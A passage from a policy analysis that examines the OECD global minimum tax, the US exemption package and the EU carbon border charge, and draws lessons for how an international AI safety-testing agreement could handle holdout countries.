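A temporary exemption also protected profit earned in the parent's own country if the corporate tax rate there was at least 20 percent. China's rate is 25 percent. The exemption covered financial years that started by the end of 2025, so other governments have had little chance to apply the undertaxed profits rule to Chinese companies' domestic profit.

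### What predicts adoption

Koch and colleagues then tested whether countries respond to one another. For each of 104 countries, they measured how far the ten countries that invested most in it had adopted the parent-country rule and the undertaxed profits rule. They used these measurements to predict whether the country itself had a domestic top-up tax by 2026, controlling for its corporate tax rate, tax-haven status, foreign investment, and the size of its economy and labour force.

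A country was 7.7 percentage points more likely to have the domestic tax when adoption of the parent-country rule among its ten main investors was 10 points higher. If each investor counts equally, 10 points is equivalent to one more investor adopting the rule. For the undertaxed profits rule, the same difference in adoption was associated with a 3-point lower likelihood of having the domestic tax, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

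The result for the parent-country rule fits what low-tax governments say about their own motives, but it is a correlation across countries at one point in time, so it can't show who moved first. It may also partly reflect geography, because the regression doesn't account for EU membership. European countries get much of their investment from one another, EU law makes most of those investor countries adopt the parent-country rule, and 23 of the 27 EU members have the domestic top-up tax. A European country would therefore tend to have both adopting investors and a domestic tax, even if neither had caused the other. The estimate is also rough, with a standard error consistent with an effect anywhere from almost nothing to about 15 points.

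The undertaxed profits rule may still have moved some countries, despite the other result. Every country that has it also has the parent-country rule, so only the 14 countries with the parent-country rule alone help to separate the two effects. The uncertainty range includes a gain of about 5 points for every 10.

More importantly, the regression measures adoption in the wrong places to test the backstop. Suppose a Chinese company has a lightly taxed subsidiary in a small Asian country and factories in Germany and Japan. The undertaxed profits rule exposes the company to extra tax through those factories, whether or not German and Japanese companies invest in the small country. A better test would account for where the multinationals in each low-tax country have their other subsidiaries, and whether those places apply the rule. It would also check whether the parents' governments changed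 their laws, whereas Koch and colleagues' regression covers only the domestic top-up tax.

Judging by the figures, low-tax countries probably responded to the prospect that the parent company's country would collect the tax. It is still unclear whether the undertaxed profits rule, the last step in the order, adds anything, and the largest holdouts have not joined.

### Cui's case for staying out

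Cui, a tax law professor at the University of British Columbia, thinks the supposed power of the undertaxed profits rule is largely an illusion. Cui starts by assuming that each government tries to maximise national income, which includes the profits of its own multinationals. A German tax on a German company's foreign profit therefore leaves Germany's national income unchanged, while a Singaporean tax on the same profit reduces it.

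Adopting the parent-country rule encourages low-tax countries to introduce their own top-up taxes. These come first in the order, so the low-tax countries collect the money instead of the parent's country. Cui cites estimates by the economists Clemens Fuest and Florian Neumeier that Germany could collect €5.1 to €6.7 billion a year from its companies' lightly taxed foreign profits if no host country reacted. If all of them introduced top-up taxes, that money would go to them, and Germany would gain only €1.7 to €1.9 billion, because its companies would have less reason to move profit out of the country.

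On this view the scheme is unstable. A low-tax country introduces its own top-up tax because the countries where parent companies are based have adopted their rule. Once it does, those countries no longer have a reason to keep the rule, and if they repeal it, the low-tax country no longer has a reason to keep its tax.

The undertaxed profits rule was supposed to prevent this by punishing any parent company's country that stayed out. Cui argues that it can't, because the parent's country loses income whether it joins or not. Even if that country adopts its rule, the low-tax country will take the revenue.

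Cui also doubts that the threat works on the low-tax country directly. In Cui's example, a company needs a return of 10 percent to invest. The low-tax country offers a project that costs $100 and returns $9, and adds a $1 tax break to bring the return up to 10 percent. The company also has a $100 project in an adopting country that returns $12, and that country charges it $1 to cancel out the tax break. The company is then better off skipping the low-tax project and investing the money elsewhere at 10 percent. It would also skip the project if the low-tax country withdrew the tax break. The low-tax government loses the investment either way, so it gains nothing by adopting a top-up tax.

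If the project in the adopting country returned only $10, the company might leave that country instead, and the country would lose the project by trying to enforce the rule. The threat might work only when the company earns enough in both countries to stay in both whatever happens. Cui considers such cases unusual, since each government could then have taxed the company more heavily to begin with.

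Cui allows one exception. If a country taxes its multinationals' domestic profits too lightly, the undertaxed profits rule lets other countries collect extra tax from those companies. The home government can prevent this by collecting the tax itself, and the country loses no national income because the money stays there. A holdout with leading AI developers is in a similar position, and may prefer to regulate them itself rather than let other governments do it.

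Vella is unconvinced by the general argument. Governments may have aims other than national income. Even if they don't, the loss to the parent's country depends on who ultimately owns its multinationals and who bears the tax, and there is little evidence on this. For example, much of a German company's loss would fall on foreigners if they held most of its shares. Vella also argues that once governments have the parent-country rule, for whatever reason, they want others to adopt the undertaxed profits rule to support it. Since the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia and others have already signed up, Vella considers the dispute over incentives moot.

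Events since 2024 give each of them some support. The scheme hasn't unravelled, and the number of countries with the parent-country rule rose from 32 to 47. But it rose by only one in 2026, and the United States, China and India have behaved much as Cui expected. EU members can't simply repeal the rules on their own, so the fact that they have kept them is weak evidence about whether the incentives work. A coalition may need a separate legal obligation like this to keep enforcing a backstop that costs its members money.

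### Competing below the floor

Many of the low-tax countries that joined attract companies by keeping their old rates for businesses below the €750 million threshold. Ireland, for example, charges most companies 12.5 percent and applies a top-up tax only to large groups. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (Haufler and Kato, 2024) finds that the minimum tax covers about 30 percent of multinationals but roughly 90 percent of their profits, which leaves more than €300 billion of profit outside it. The paper's model suggests that a minimum rate close to 15 percent is enough to make tax havens split their rates in this way, and that the tax is still worth having, with a worldwide revenue gain of $149 to $156 billion.

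Governments can also give the money back through tax credits. Under the common rules, an ordinary credit reduces the tax a company is treated as having paid, but a credit that the government will pay out in cash within four years counts as income instead. Suppose a company earns €100 million, owes €15 million in tax, receives a €10 million credit and, for simplicity, has no exclusion for real activity.

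| Type of credit | Tax rate under the rules | Top-up tax | Net payment by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 ÷ 100 = 5% | €10 million | €15 million |
| Refundable in cash | 15 ÷ 110 = 13.6% | €1.5 million | €6.5 million |

With the refundable credit, the company pays less than half of what the minimum rate would suggest, even though every country has followed the rules. Grants work much the same way. Koch and colleagues list Barbados, Belgium, Brazil, Hungary, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands and Singapore among the countries that have introduced or redesigned credits to fit the rules. After introducing a 15 percent tax, Bermuda added credits based on staff and spending, aimed mainly at multinational insurers.

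This kind of competition favours governments with cash to spend. A poor country can offer a tax holiday without spending money up front, but the minimum tax makes the holiday much less valuable, and a refundable credit has to come out of the budget. The countries that enforce the scheme also benefit unevenly. Bray, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in *QDMTTs Leave Geographic Disparity Between Increased Pillar Two Costs and Revenues*, expect most of the extra revenue to go to low-tax countries, while European companies face about €1.2 billion in additional compliance costs, plus €517 million a year in recurring ones. They report that some EU members are reconsidering the policy. Three of the paper's four authors belong to the Tax Foundation, an American research group that has often criticised the tax, but their point about revenue agrees with Cui's.

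The minimum tax probably still helped end the decades-long fall in headline corporate rates, which stopped around 2021, although the pandemic had also left governments short of money. Koch and colleagues think the tax does much more to discourage companies from moving profit on paper than from moving real business. For AI safety, the equivalent would be a rule that stops developers from registering in a holdout country to avoid regulation, but not from building their data centres there.

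### Applying the same order to safety tests

The order of collection could be adapted to AI. In a hypothetical version, members of a safety agreement would require a developer to test each frontier model before release, and three groups of regulators could be responsible in turn:

1. The regulator in the developer's home country tests the model.
2. If it doesn't, the regulator in a host country, where the developer trains or runs the model, does so.
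3. If neither does, any member where the developer has an affiliate may require the test and charge the affiliate for it.

A developer's home regulator would have the first chance to test its models, whereas the tax rules give the host country the first chance to collect. Trager and colleagues' certification plan also relies on home regulators, to keep developers' secrets from foreign inspectors. This order would also give a country that has not adopted the minimums a reason to act, just as the prospect of losing revenue does in tax. China, for example, might prefer testing Chinese models itself to having Japanese or French officials demand access to them.

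As with the tax, the third step wouldn't depend on any one member. If a developer had offices in two member countries and one left the agreement, the other could still require the full test. The members couldn't divide a test as they divide €8 million, but they could use the formula to choose who leads it and how to share the cost.

The comparison is weak on timing. A tax authority can read the accounts after the year ends, send a bill, and carry forward whatever it fails to collect. A safety test is useful mainly before release. If a developer has already published an open-weight model that helps people make a biological weapon, a test the following year can't undo the damage. Members would have to bar the affiliate from offering the model until it passed, which is a market-access condition, and the developer could still release the model everywhere else.

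Access to the model is another difficulty. Tax officials can do much of their work from a group's financial accounts, but safety testers need the model itself and sometimes details of its training. The affiliate may be a sales office that has neither. A member can fine or close the office, but it can't test the model properly if the parent company refuses to cooperate.

The members' incentives also differ. A gains €4.6 million when B leaves the tax scheme, whereas a country that leaves a testing scheme gives the remaining members more work that requires scarce specialists. A fee could cover the cost, but governments are unlikely to compete for the job as they might for tax revenue. Each would prefer that another member did the testing, which brings back the free-rider problem.

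Charging developers after the event would be closer to how the tax works. The hypothetical developer discussed earlier would spend $40 million a year on testing, security and audits if it met the standard. If it skipped all of this, members could charge its affiliates the same $40 million and divide the money using the formula. The developer would then save nothing by staying in a holdout, so careful companies would be less exposed to cheaper rivals. But its models would be no safer, and it might choose to pay the charge so it could release them a few months sooner. The holdout's government could also refund the charge through a grant, much as low-tax countries now return part of the minimum tax.

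## The undertaxed profits rule: the exemption for US companies and the legal challenge

The United States never adopted the global minimum tax. In January 2026 it won an exemption for its companies from both rules that other governments could have used to collect the tax on those companies' profits in third countries. A court case may weaken the undertaxed profits rule further. The rule's opponents argue that a country has no right to tax profits earned elsewhere.

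### How the United States won the exemption

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the White House issued a memorandum on the minimum tax. According to Martínez (2026), in *The Challenge of the Undertaxed Profits Rule (UTPR)*, the OECD agreement had no force in the United States under the memorandum unless Congress adopted it. The White House also told officials to prepare responses to foreign taxes that the administration considered extraterritorial or discriminatory.

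Congress then drafted a retaliatory tax. Section 899 of its 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, would have raised US taxes on companies and investors from countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule or certain other taxes. Under the House version, the increase would have grown by 5 percentage points a year, up to 20 points. A Japanese carmaker could have paid more tax in the United States because Japan had adopted the rule.

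On 28 June 2025 the G7 group of large rich economies, which includes the United States, announced a shared understanding that the other members would exclude American corporate groups from the parent-country rule and the undertaxed profits rule, on both domestic and foreign profits. In exchange, according to IBFD's *EU Tax Insights from IFA 2025 Lisbon* (2025), the United States would drop section 899. Congress removed section 899 from the bill, so the United States gave up only a tax it had threatened to impose.

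The OECD announced on 5 January 2026 that all 147 countries and jurisdictions in its tax forum had agreed on a "side-by-side" package, which put the G7's bargain into the common rules. Congress could still revive the threat of retaliation, but the law firm Mayer Brown suggests that this would be less likely if other countries adopted the exemption promptly.

### What the package switches off

A multinational group whose top parent company is in a qualifying country can now choose to have its top-up tax set to zero under the parent-country rule and the undertaxed profits rule. The choice covers the group's profits everywhere, and it also stops a country where the group has an intermediate holding company from collecting this tax. A foreign group can't qualify by putting an American holding company in the middle of its structure.

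Domestic top-up taxes still apply. In the earlier example, a group owed €8 million on the profits of a subsidiary in a low-tax country. If the group's parent were American, countries A and B could no longer collect any of that money for financial years starting in 2026 or later. The low-tax country could still collect all of it through a domestic top-up tax. If it did not, only the United States could collect anything, under its own weaker rules.

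Under the package, a domestic top-up tax that exempted American companies would lose its official recognition, and therefore its priority over other countries' charges, according to Mayer Brown. So a low-tax country that wants to keep collecting from German and Japanese groups has a reason to tax American groups too.

The package also changes what happens when some countries exempt American groups before others do. Under the original formula, if B stopped applying the undertaxed profits rule, A could collect the whole €8 million. Now, if B exempts American groups before A does, A can collect no more than its original share of €3.4 million, and the other €4.6 million goes uncollected. For American groups, the rule can no longer collect the full amount without the participation of every country that had a share.

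### How a country qualifies

A country has to meet several conditions before its companies can use the full exemption:

- a headline corporate tax rate of at least 20 percent, including regional taxes;
- a domestic top-up tax, or another minimum tax of at least 15 percent based on the profits in companies' accounts, that covers a substantial part of large groups' income;
- a broad tax on companies' foreign profits, even those not paid out to the parent, with safeguards against profit shifting;
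- no material risk that large groups will pay less than 15 percent overall on their domestic profits or on their foreign profits;
- a credit for the domestic top-up taxes that its companies pay abroad.

These laws generally had to be in place before 2026, though the forum can accept a later date. Milin and Georges argue in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* that the forum designed the conditions to match existing American law. The United States was the only country on the list when the package came out.

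A narrower exemption shields only the profits a group earns in its parent's country, and only from the undertaxed profits rule. It replaces the temporary exemption that protected Chinese companies' domestic profits until the end of 2025. To qualify, a country must meet the domestic conditions but doesn't have to tax foreign profits broadly. China's tax rate is high enough, but China has no domestic top-up tax, and no country had qualified as of January 2026. Chinese groups may therefore face the undertaxed profits rule on lightly taxed profits at home while American groups are exempt.

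The United States could lose its status if it cut its corporate tax rate too far or repealed its alternative minimum tax, which charges very large companies 15 percent of the profits in their accounts. Milin and Georges, writing for an American coalition that campaigns against tax havens, say the Treasury has already been weakening that tax through regulations. The Treasury says its changes won't affect the exemption.

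The forum must also review the arrangement by 2029. According to RegFollower, it will examine how many countries have domestic top-up taxes and whether groups are changing their structures to shift profits. The members have promised to act if they find substantial risks. But the forum normally decides by consensus, so the United States would have to agree to any change that hurt its companies.

### Why the American system is weaker

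American law already taxes companies' foreign profits at a minimum rate, but it applies the rate to all of those profits together. The global minimum tax applies its rate to the profits in each country separately. Milin and Georges give the example of a company that earns $100 in each of two countries, one with a 20 percent tax and the other with none. For simplicity, both systems in the example use a 15 percent minimum.

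Under the global rules, the company owes nothing more in the country with the 20 percent tax and $15 in the country with none. Under the American method, it has paid $20 on $200 of profit, an average of 10 percent. It owes only another $10, because the tax it paid in one country partly makes up for the tax it avoided in the other.

Averaging also makes it more attractive to move profit to a tax haven. Suppose the company starts with all $200 in the country with the 20 percent tax:

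| Profit at 20% | Profit at 0% | Total tax, each country separately | Total tax, using the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0 | $40.00 | $40 |
| $150 | $50 | $37.50 | $30 |
| $100 | $100 | $35.00 | $30 |

Moving the first $50 saves $2.50 under the global rules and $10 under the American method. The actual American minimum rate is also lower than the global one, at between 12.6 and 14 percent. American law is broader in some respects, since it covers every US multinational, while the global tax covers only the largest groups.

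A domestic top-up tax in the haven would close most of this gap. The haven would collect its own $15 from the American company. The company would then have paid more than the minimum on average and would owe nothing more at home. The gap matters most in places without a top-up tax, such as the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands.

### Surrender or recognition of equivalence

The package looks like a surrender to the strongest holdout. The United States threatened other countries' companies, and six months after the G7 statement it had an exemption built around its own laws. Martínez observes that companies from countries with less bargaining power may still face the full undertaxed profits rule. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* argues that the exemptions materially weaken the rule as a backstop.

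The United States also won a concession that benefits companies everywhere. It had long complained that the minimum tax treated its research credit worse than similar credits in other countries. The package lets groups count many credits for spending or production as tax paid, up to a limit based on their payroll or physical assets. The company in the earlier example earned €100 million, paid €5 million in tax after an ordinary credit and owed €10 million in top-up tax. If its payroll is €100 million and the credit qualifies, it can now count €5.5 million of the credit as tax paid, which raises its tax rate from 5 to 10.5 percent and cuts its top-up tax to €4.5 million.

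The other reading is that the forum accepted a different system as good enough and saved most of its own. Martínez calls the result "regulated coexistence" and compares it to a peace treaty. American law already taxed foreign profits at a minimum rate before the global tax existed, and the conditions give other governments some grounds to object if Congress weakens that tax. Milin and Georges dislike the package but prefer it to abandoning the global minimum tax or provoking American retaliation.

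The evidence since January 2026 supports parts of both accounts. The test for equivalence was hardly independent, because the G7 had promised the exemption before the forum settled the conditions. But low-tax countries have not rushed to repeal their domestic taxes. OECD Pillars' *Pillar Two Developments Tracker* (2026) reports that Montenegro published a law introducing such a tax in March and that Saudi Arabia announced in November that it would start one in 2027.

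The incentive to keep these taxes may still weaken. A low-tax country used to know that if it didn't tax the American companies operating there, other governments would. Now it may be able to save those companies money by repealing its tax, which would be worthwhile if the benefit to the country exceeded the revenue it lost from other multinationals. The countries most likely to do this are those where most of the large multinationals are American.

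### Objections from other countries

Several governments objected while the forum was still negotiating. Motala (2026), in *G7 France*, reports that China, Poland and the Czech Republic complained that they would not be eligible, and that Estonia worried about competitiveness. The European Union had also criticised Canada, which held the G7 presidency in 2025, for helping to broker the exemption.

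Milin and Georges say other countries can ask to qualify for the exemption in 2027 and 2028. Wolters Kluwer names China, India and Brazil as possible applicants. Each approval would further reduce the number of companies that the undertaxed profits rule covers. But a country would first have to adopt a tax system much like the American one, which would be a real improvement in some holdouts.

Amending the EU's minimum tax directive would have required every member state's agreement. The European Commission avoided this by announcing in January 2026 that the new exemptions counted as an international agreement of a kind the directive already allowed. Commentators published by Wolters Kluwer doubt whether this is a sufficient legal basis.

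Most governments still needed to change their own laws. By 26 November 2026, according to OECD Pillars, they had reached very different stages:

| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Enacted at least part of the package | Australia, Finland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Singapore |
| Approved by parliament, publication not yet confirmed | Bulgaria, Sweden |
| Approved by the lower house | Germany, Netherlands |
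| Bill before parliament | Austria, Britain, Ireland, Luxembourg, Norway |
| Proposal or consultation | Denmark, South Korea |
| Government proposal rejected | France |

Australia had enacted other parts of the package, but its exemption for American groups was still a proposal. Some other countries, such as Slovenia, consider their existing laws flexible enough to allow the exemption. Britain's House of Commons passed a resolution in November intended to give the exemption temporary effect while the bill goes through Parliament.

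France is the most awkward case because its government had taken part in the G7 agreement. On 28 October 2026 the National Assembly rejected a government amendment to introduce the exemption, so the existing law stands. The government still has time to try again, because groups usually file their returns 15 months after the end of the year and a law passed late in 2026 can apply from the start of that year, as the German and Dutch bills show.

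### Can a country tax profits earned elsewhere?

Most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, such as a branch or a factory, and then only the profits that belong to that establishment. Critics say the undertaxed profits rule breaks this principle. In the worked example, A charges a local subsidiary €3.4 million because a sister company in another country paid too little tax. The subsidiary doesn't own the sister company and may never have traded with it.

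The rule's first design, called the undertaxed *payments* rule, had a clearer link to the taxing country. It applied when a local company made a deductible payment to a lightly taxed affiliate abroad, and the country could refuse the deduction to protect its own tax revenue. The OECD's final model rules of December 2021 dropped the payment requirement, so the group's presence in the country is enough.

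Martínez describes the main defence, which comes from the legal scholars Allison Christians, Stephen Shay and Takato Masuda. They argue that A taxes only its own local company, which it has every right to do, and uses the foreign profits to set the size of the bill. Other defenders, including Reuven Avi-Yonah, consider the local company's presence a sufficient link under international law.

Two French cases suggest how judges might divide. Both concerned laws that tax a French parent on the profits of a foreign company it controls. In *Schneider Electric*, France's highest administrative court decided that France was taxing a Swiss company's business profits, which the treaty with Switzerland did not allow. In *Rubis*, the same court accepted a later version of the law because that version treated the money as the French company's own income. A court that followed *Rubis* would probably look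 more favourably on the undertaxed profits rule. But unlike the French parents, a subsidiary that pays under the undertaxed profits rule often does not control the company whose profits were undertaxed.

Critics also argue that the rule discriminates against foreign-owned companies, a practice many treaties forbid. Suppose two identical subsidiaries in A belong to groups with the same low-taxed profits elsewhere. The subsidiary whose group's home country has already collected the top-up tax pays nothing, while the one whose group comes from a holdout has to pay. Defenders reply that this depends on whether any country has collected the tax, and that the owner's nationality is irrelevant. The American exemption makes this reply less convincing, because a Chinese group may now pay where an American group with the same profits and taxes would not.

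Governments could have avoided much of this dispute by amending their treaties. Martínez thinks they didn't because every country would have had to ratify the change, and approval by the US Senate was doubtful. They wrote the rule into national laws instead, which was faster but left courts to decide whether those laws comply with the treaties, and the answer may differ by country. Martínez considers the rule most vulnerable to legal challenge when it applies to a branch of a foreign company, because treaties already limit what a country can tax in that case.

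### The challenge in the EU's highest court

The American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce, a US business group, challenged the rule before the Belgian Constitutional Court in July 2024, according to RegFollower. On 17 July 2025 that court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union, where it became case C-519/25.

In *Case C-519/25, American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), a Belgian court asks whether the EU directive violates EU law by making local companies pay tax on other companies' profits abroad. Its questions cover the rights to property and to run a business, equal treatment, freedom of establishment and the principle that a state's taxing power is tied to its territory. The court also points out that the directive does not take into account how much each local company can afford. In the worked example,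 a subsidiary that earns €1 million a year could face a tax bill of €3.4 million.

A group of law professors filed a brief in defence of the rule in November 2025, arguing among other things that the applicants had suffered no direct harm. The court dismissed an earlier case brought by a Dutch company against the directive because the directive applied generally and did not single the company out, according to Bloomberg Tax's *European Union Gazettes ECJ Judgment on Global Minimum Taxation* (2025). The Belgian case avoids that obstacle because a national court referred the question to the court.

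PwC's *EMEA Tax & Legal Insurance Newsflash* estimated that a decision would take 12 to 24 months from the referral, so it could come as late as July 2027. Martínez described the case as pending in July 2026. No judgment appears to have followed, nor any opinion from an Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules.

If the court strikes the rule down, it could disappear throughout the EU, which includes most of the countries that have it. Groups from China, India and other holdouts would gain more than American groups, which already have an exemption starting in 2026. If the court upholds the rule, companies could still argue in national courts that it breaches particular tax treaties.

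### When the holdout is home to most of the companies

An AI safety agreement without the United States would face a similar problem. Most leading AI developers are American, so a backstop would fall heavily on companies whose government has the motive and the power to defend them. Washington could threaten participants' exporters and investors, as it did with section 899, or restrict their access to American chips and models. It would probably ask participants to accept US law as equivalent, and if Congress had required little of AI developers, the agreed floor would be correspondingly low.

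Participants may find it easier to defend a rule that applies only on their own territory. Domestic top-up taxes survived the American campaign, while the two rules that covered profits elsewhere did not. For AI, the equivalent of the domestic tax would be a requirement that developers test any model they offer in a member country. The secondary rule sketched earlier, under which Japan or France could demand a test because a developer had an office there, would be easier to bargain away. Even a purely local rule wouldn't be safe, since Washington has also pressured Europe over digital rules that apply to business there.

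Tax treaties wouldn't restrict a safety test, and its link to the regulating country could be stronger than in tax. A model trained in the United States can harm people in Japan, whereas a company's low tax bill in Bermuda does little direct damage to Japan. A charge based on a developer's worldwide profits would be more open to the objection in the Belgian case.

If participants did accept American rules as equivalent, they would need to avoid the averaging problem. A US regulator might approve a developer's safety programme as a whole, so that careful testing of one model made up for weak testing of another. Participants could prevent this by requiring each frontier model to meet the standard separately.

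An exemption would also do more harm in AI than in tax. Governments that exempt American multinationals can still collect money from everyone else, and a euro is worth the same whoever pays it. A safety agreement that exempted American developers might cover only a small part of the risk. Participants could limit the harm by making recognition expire after a year or two unless they voted to renew it. The holdout would then need their agreement to keep its exemption, whereas under the tax package the other countries need American agreement to change it.

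## The EU's carbon border charge and the limits set by trade law

Since January 2026 the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) has charged importers for the greenhouse gases that foreign factories emit when they make steel, cement and a few other materials. CBAM is closer to an AI import rule than the minimum tax is, because the charge depends on how a company abroad made its product, which a customs officer can't tell by inspecting it. The charge also has to comply with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, as an AI import rule would.

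### How the charge works

The charge extends the EU's carbon market to imports. Since 2005, European power stations and heavy industry have needed a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. This makes European steel more expensive to produce than steel from countries with weaker climate rules (Centre for European Reform, *Where extending the EU’s carbon border adjustment mechanism does*). The EU long compensated its factories by giving them many of their permits free. It is now phasing out the free permits and charging importers instead.

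An importer works out its bill in five steps:

1. It adds up the iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity it imported during the year.
2. It finds the emissions behind each tonne. It can use the foreign factory's own figures if an accredited verifier has checked them, or a default value published by the European Commission.
3. It subtracts an amount for the free permits that a European factory would still receive for the same product.
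4. It subtracts any carbon price the producer has already paid at home.
5. It buys a certificate for each remaining tonne of carbon dioxide and surrenders the certificates to the authorities.

The price of a certificate follows the average price at the EU's permit auctions. According to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*, the price was €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026. It changed little in the second quarter and rose to €82.32 in the third.

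Under step 4, only money the producer has actually paid counts toward the credit. If its government refunds some of it, the credit shrinks, according to WTO Center's *How will the carbon price paid in a third country be discounted*. A holdout therefore can't escape the charge by taxing its steelmakers and then refunding them.

Companies that import less than 50 tonnes of the covered materials a year are exempt from the scheme, unless they import electricity or hydrogen. The European Parliament's *CBAM* estimates that the exemption frees 90 percent of importers while keeping 99 percent of the emissions covered. An AI standard could use a similar exemption, since a few companies train nearly all frontier models.

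### One shipment of steel

Suppose an importer buys 1,000 tonnes of steel in early 2026 from a mill that emits 2.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. A European mill would get free permits based on a benchmark of, say, 1.4 tonnes. In 2026 the EU still grants 97.5 percent of that amount, or 1.365 tonnes. The importer therefore owes certificates for 2.2 − 1.365 = 0.835 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, or 835 certificates for the whole purchase.

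The mill may also have paid a carbon price at home. For simplicity, the EU in this example converts any such payment into certificates at the current price of €75.36.

| Carbon price in the mill's country | Paid at home | Certificates due | Paid to the EU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 835 | €62,926 | €62,926 |
| €20 a tonne, on 300 of the 2,200 tonnes | €6,000 | 755 | €56,926 | €62,926 |
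| €20 a tonne, on all 2,200 tonnes | €44,000 | 251 | €18,926 | €62,926 |

The total is the same in every row. As with the domestic top-up tax, the exporting country can't remove the charge, but it can keep some of the money by collecting it first. The middle row is more realistic, because most carbon markets outside Europe also give away many of their permits.

The charge will rise as European mills lose their free permits. At the same certificate price, the charge on the shipment with no carbon price at home would be €111,457 in 2030, when European mills will get free permits for 51.5 percent of the benchmark, and €165,792 in 2034, when they will get none.

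Companies that can't document their emissions pay much more. EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* put the charge on Indian hot-rolled steel at €254.13 a tonne using default emissions values, and perhaps a fifth of that using the mill's actual emissions. On 1,000 tonnes, good records would save about €200,000. This gives the mill a strong reason to invite a verifier in, even though the EU has no inspectors with a right to enter it.

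This incentive is weaker for small exporters. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, written for the climate research group Sandbag, calculates that a Chinese company exporting less than about 550 tonnes of flat steel a year may find it cheaper to use the default value than to collect actual data. A site visit probably costs about the same however much steel the mill exports.

### A first year without payments

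Importers have been incurring the carbon border charge throughout 2026, but none has paid it yet. Silva (2026) reports in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* that the Commission will start selling certificates on 1 February 2027. Importers have until 30 September 2027 to declare their 2026 imports and surrender the certificates for them. Any effects so far must come from companies preparing for the charge.

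The rules have kept changing. The exemption for small importers dates from October 2025. On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed that from January 2028 the charge would also cover 417 "downstream" goods, which contain a lot of steel or aluminium. The Commission had proposed adding about 180. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that the governments and Parliament must still formally adopt the deal.

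The extension stops companies from avoiding the charge by turning raw steel into components outside Europe and importing the components. But the charge becomes harder to justify as it extends further down the supply chain. The Centre for European Reform supports adding goods that European factories make from a lot of carbon-intensive material. It argues that adding goods with little such material, or goods that Europe already mostly imports, would raise prices and create paperwork without preventing much carbon leakage.

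Silva (2026) reports in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension* that European makers of cars, car parts and farm machinery asked for a gradual start. They fear that suppliers several steps down the supply chain won't have verified data, which would force importers to use the costly default values.

The December deal would also let the EU suspend the charge on a product in serious and unforeseen circumstances, or if import prices stay 62 percent above their five-year average for six months. The EU could suspend the charge because of high prices for at most one year in ten. Businesses might demand a similar provision in an AI agreement, in case a foreign model became much cheaper or more capable than the compliant ones.

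The Commission's July 2026 review of the EU carbon market could also weaken the charge. Neder (2026), in *EU ETS amendments*, says the review's proposals would increase the supply of free permits. If any of the extra permits go to industries that the border charge covers, importers would also get a larger deduction, because the EU has to treat them and EU producers alike.

### Does it prevent leakage?

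According to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), the scheme aims to prevent carbon leakage and promote decarbonisation worldwide. The evidence on both aims comes mostly from economic models because the charge is so new.

In 2021 UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, published one of the best-known estimates of the charge's effects. It modelled an EU carbon price of $44 a tonne, with and without the charge. Extra emissions elsewhere offset about 13 percent of the EU's cuts without the charge and about 5 percent with it. But the charge reduced global emissions by only about 0.1 percent, and developing countries' exports of the affected goods fell by 1.4 percent. In this model the charge protected the EU's cuts reasonably well but did little to change production elsewhere.

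Economists disagree about how much leakage there was to prevent. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) looked at trade in manufactured goods during the early years of the EU carbon market and found no evidence that the market had moved production abroad. But permits were cheap then, and factories got most of them free, so the finding may not hold once European producers pay the full price.

In an early report, *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*, Das describes extra costs and weaker European demand for India's small steel exporters. The carbon charge may not be the only cause. In October 2025 the Commission also proposed cutting the EU's tariff-free steel quotas by almost half and doubling the tariff on imports above them, which gave importers another reason to look for suppliers closer to home.

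### Has it spread carbon pricing?

Several of the EU's trading partners have introduced or widened carbon prices since the Commission proposed the charge in 2021. The link to the charge is clearest in Turkey, whose largest export market is the EU and whose parliament passed a climate law in 2025 that provides for a national carbon market. Crane (2026), in *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*, treats that market as one factor that will determine how much Turkish exporters owe the EU.

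China extended its national carbon market in 2025 to steel, cement and aluminium, which the EU's border charge also covers. Chinese planners had already listed these industries for inclusion in 2016, before the EU proposed the charge, so the EU may have affected the timing more than the decision. India set up a carbon credit trading scheme in 2023 while continuing to oppose the charge, and Brazil passed a carbon market law in late 2024 that will take years to apply in full. Both countries have their own climate targets, which might have led them to carbon pricing anyway.

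Britain is the clearest case of a country copying the EU's border charge. Its charge begins in 2027, at rates well below the EU's, according to *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (Silva, 2026). Britain already had a carbon price, though, so it will join the EU in charging importers, but it was not a holdout persuaded to price carbon.

The credit for a carbon price paid at home gives most governments only a modest reason to introduce one. Suppose a country makes 100 million tonnes of steel a year and sends 1 million to the EU, where importers owe €63 a tonne. A domestic carbon price would let the government keep up to €63 million a year that now goes to the EU. But if it charged all its steelmakers the same amount per tonne, they would pay €6.3 billion, 99 percent of it on steel not sold to the EU, and the government would have to deal with their opposition. The minimum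 tax puts more pressure on low-tax countries than the border charge puts on steel exporters, because it covers a group's profits in a country wherever the group sells its products.

Governments can also set up a carbon market that costs their companies very little. Neder expects Chinese companies to get only a very small discount on the EU's charge for the carbon price they pay in China, because China gives them so many free permits. Such a market may still matter, because a government can tighten it later. So far, the EU's charge has probably done more to encourage carbon markets than to encourage high carbon prices.

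### Cleaner steel for Europe, dirtier steel elsewhere

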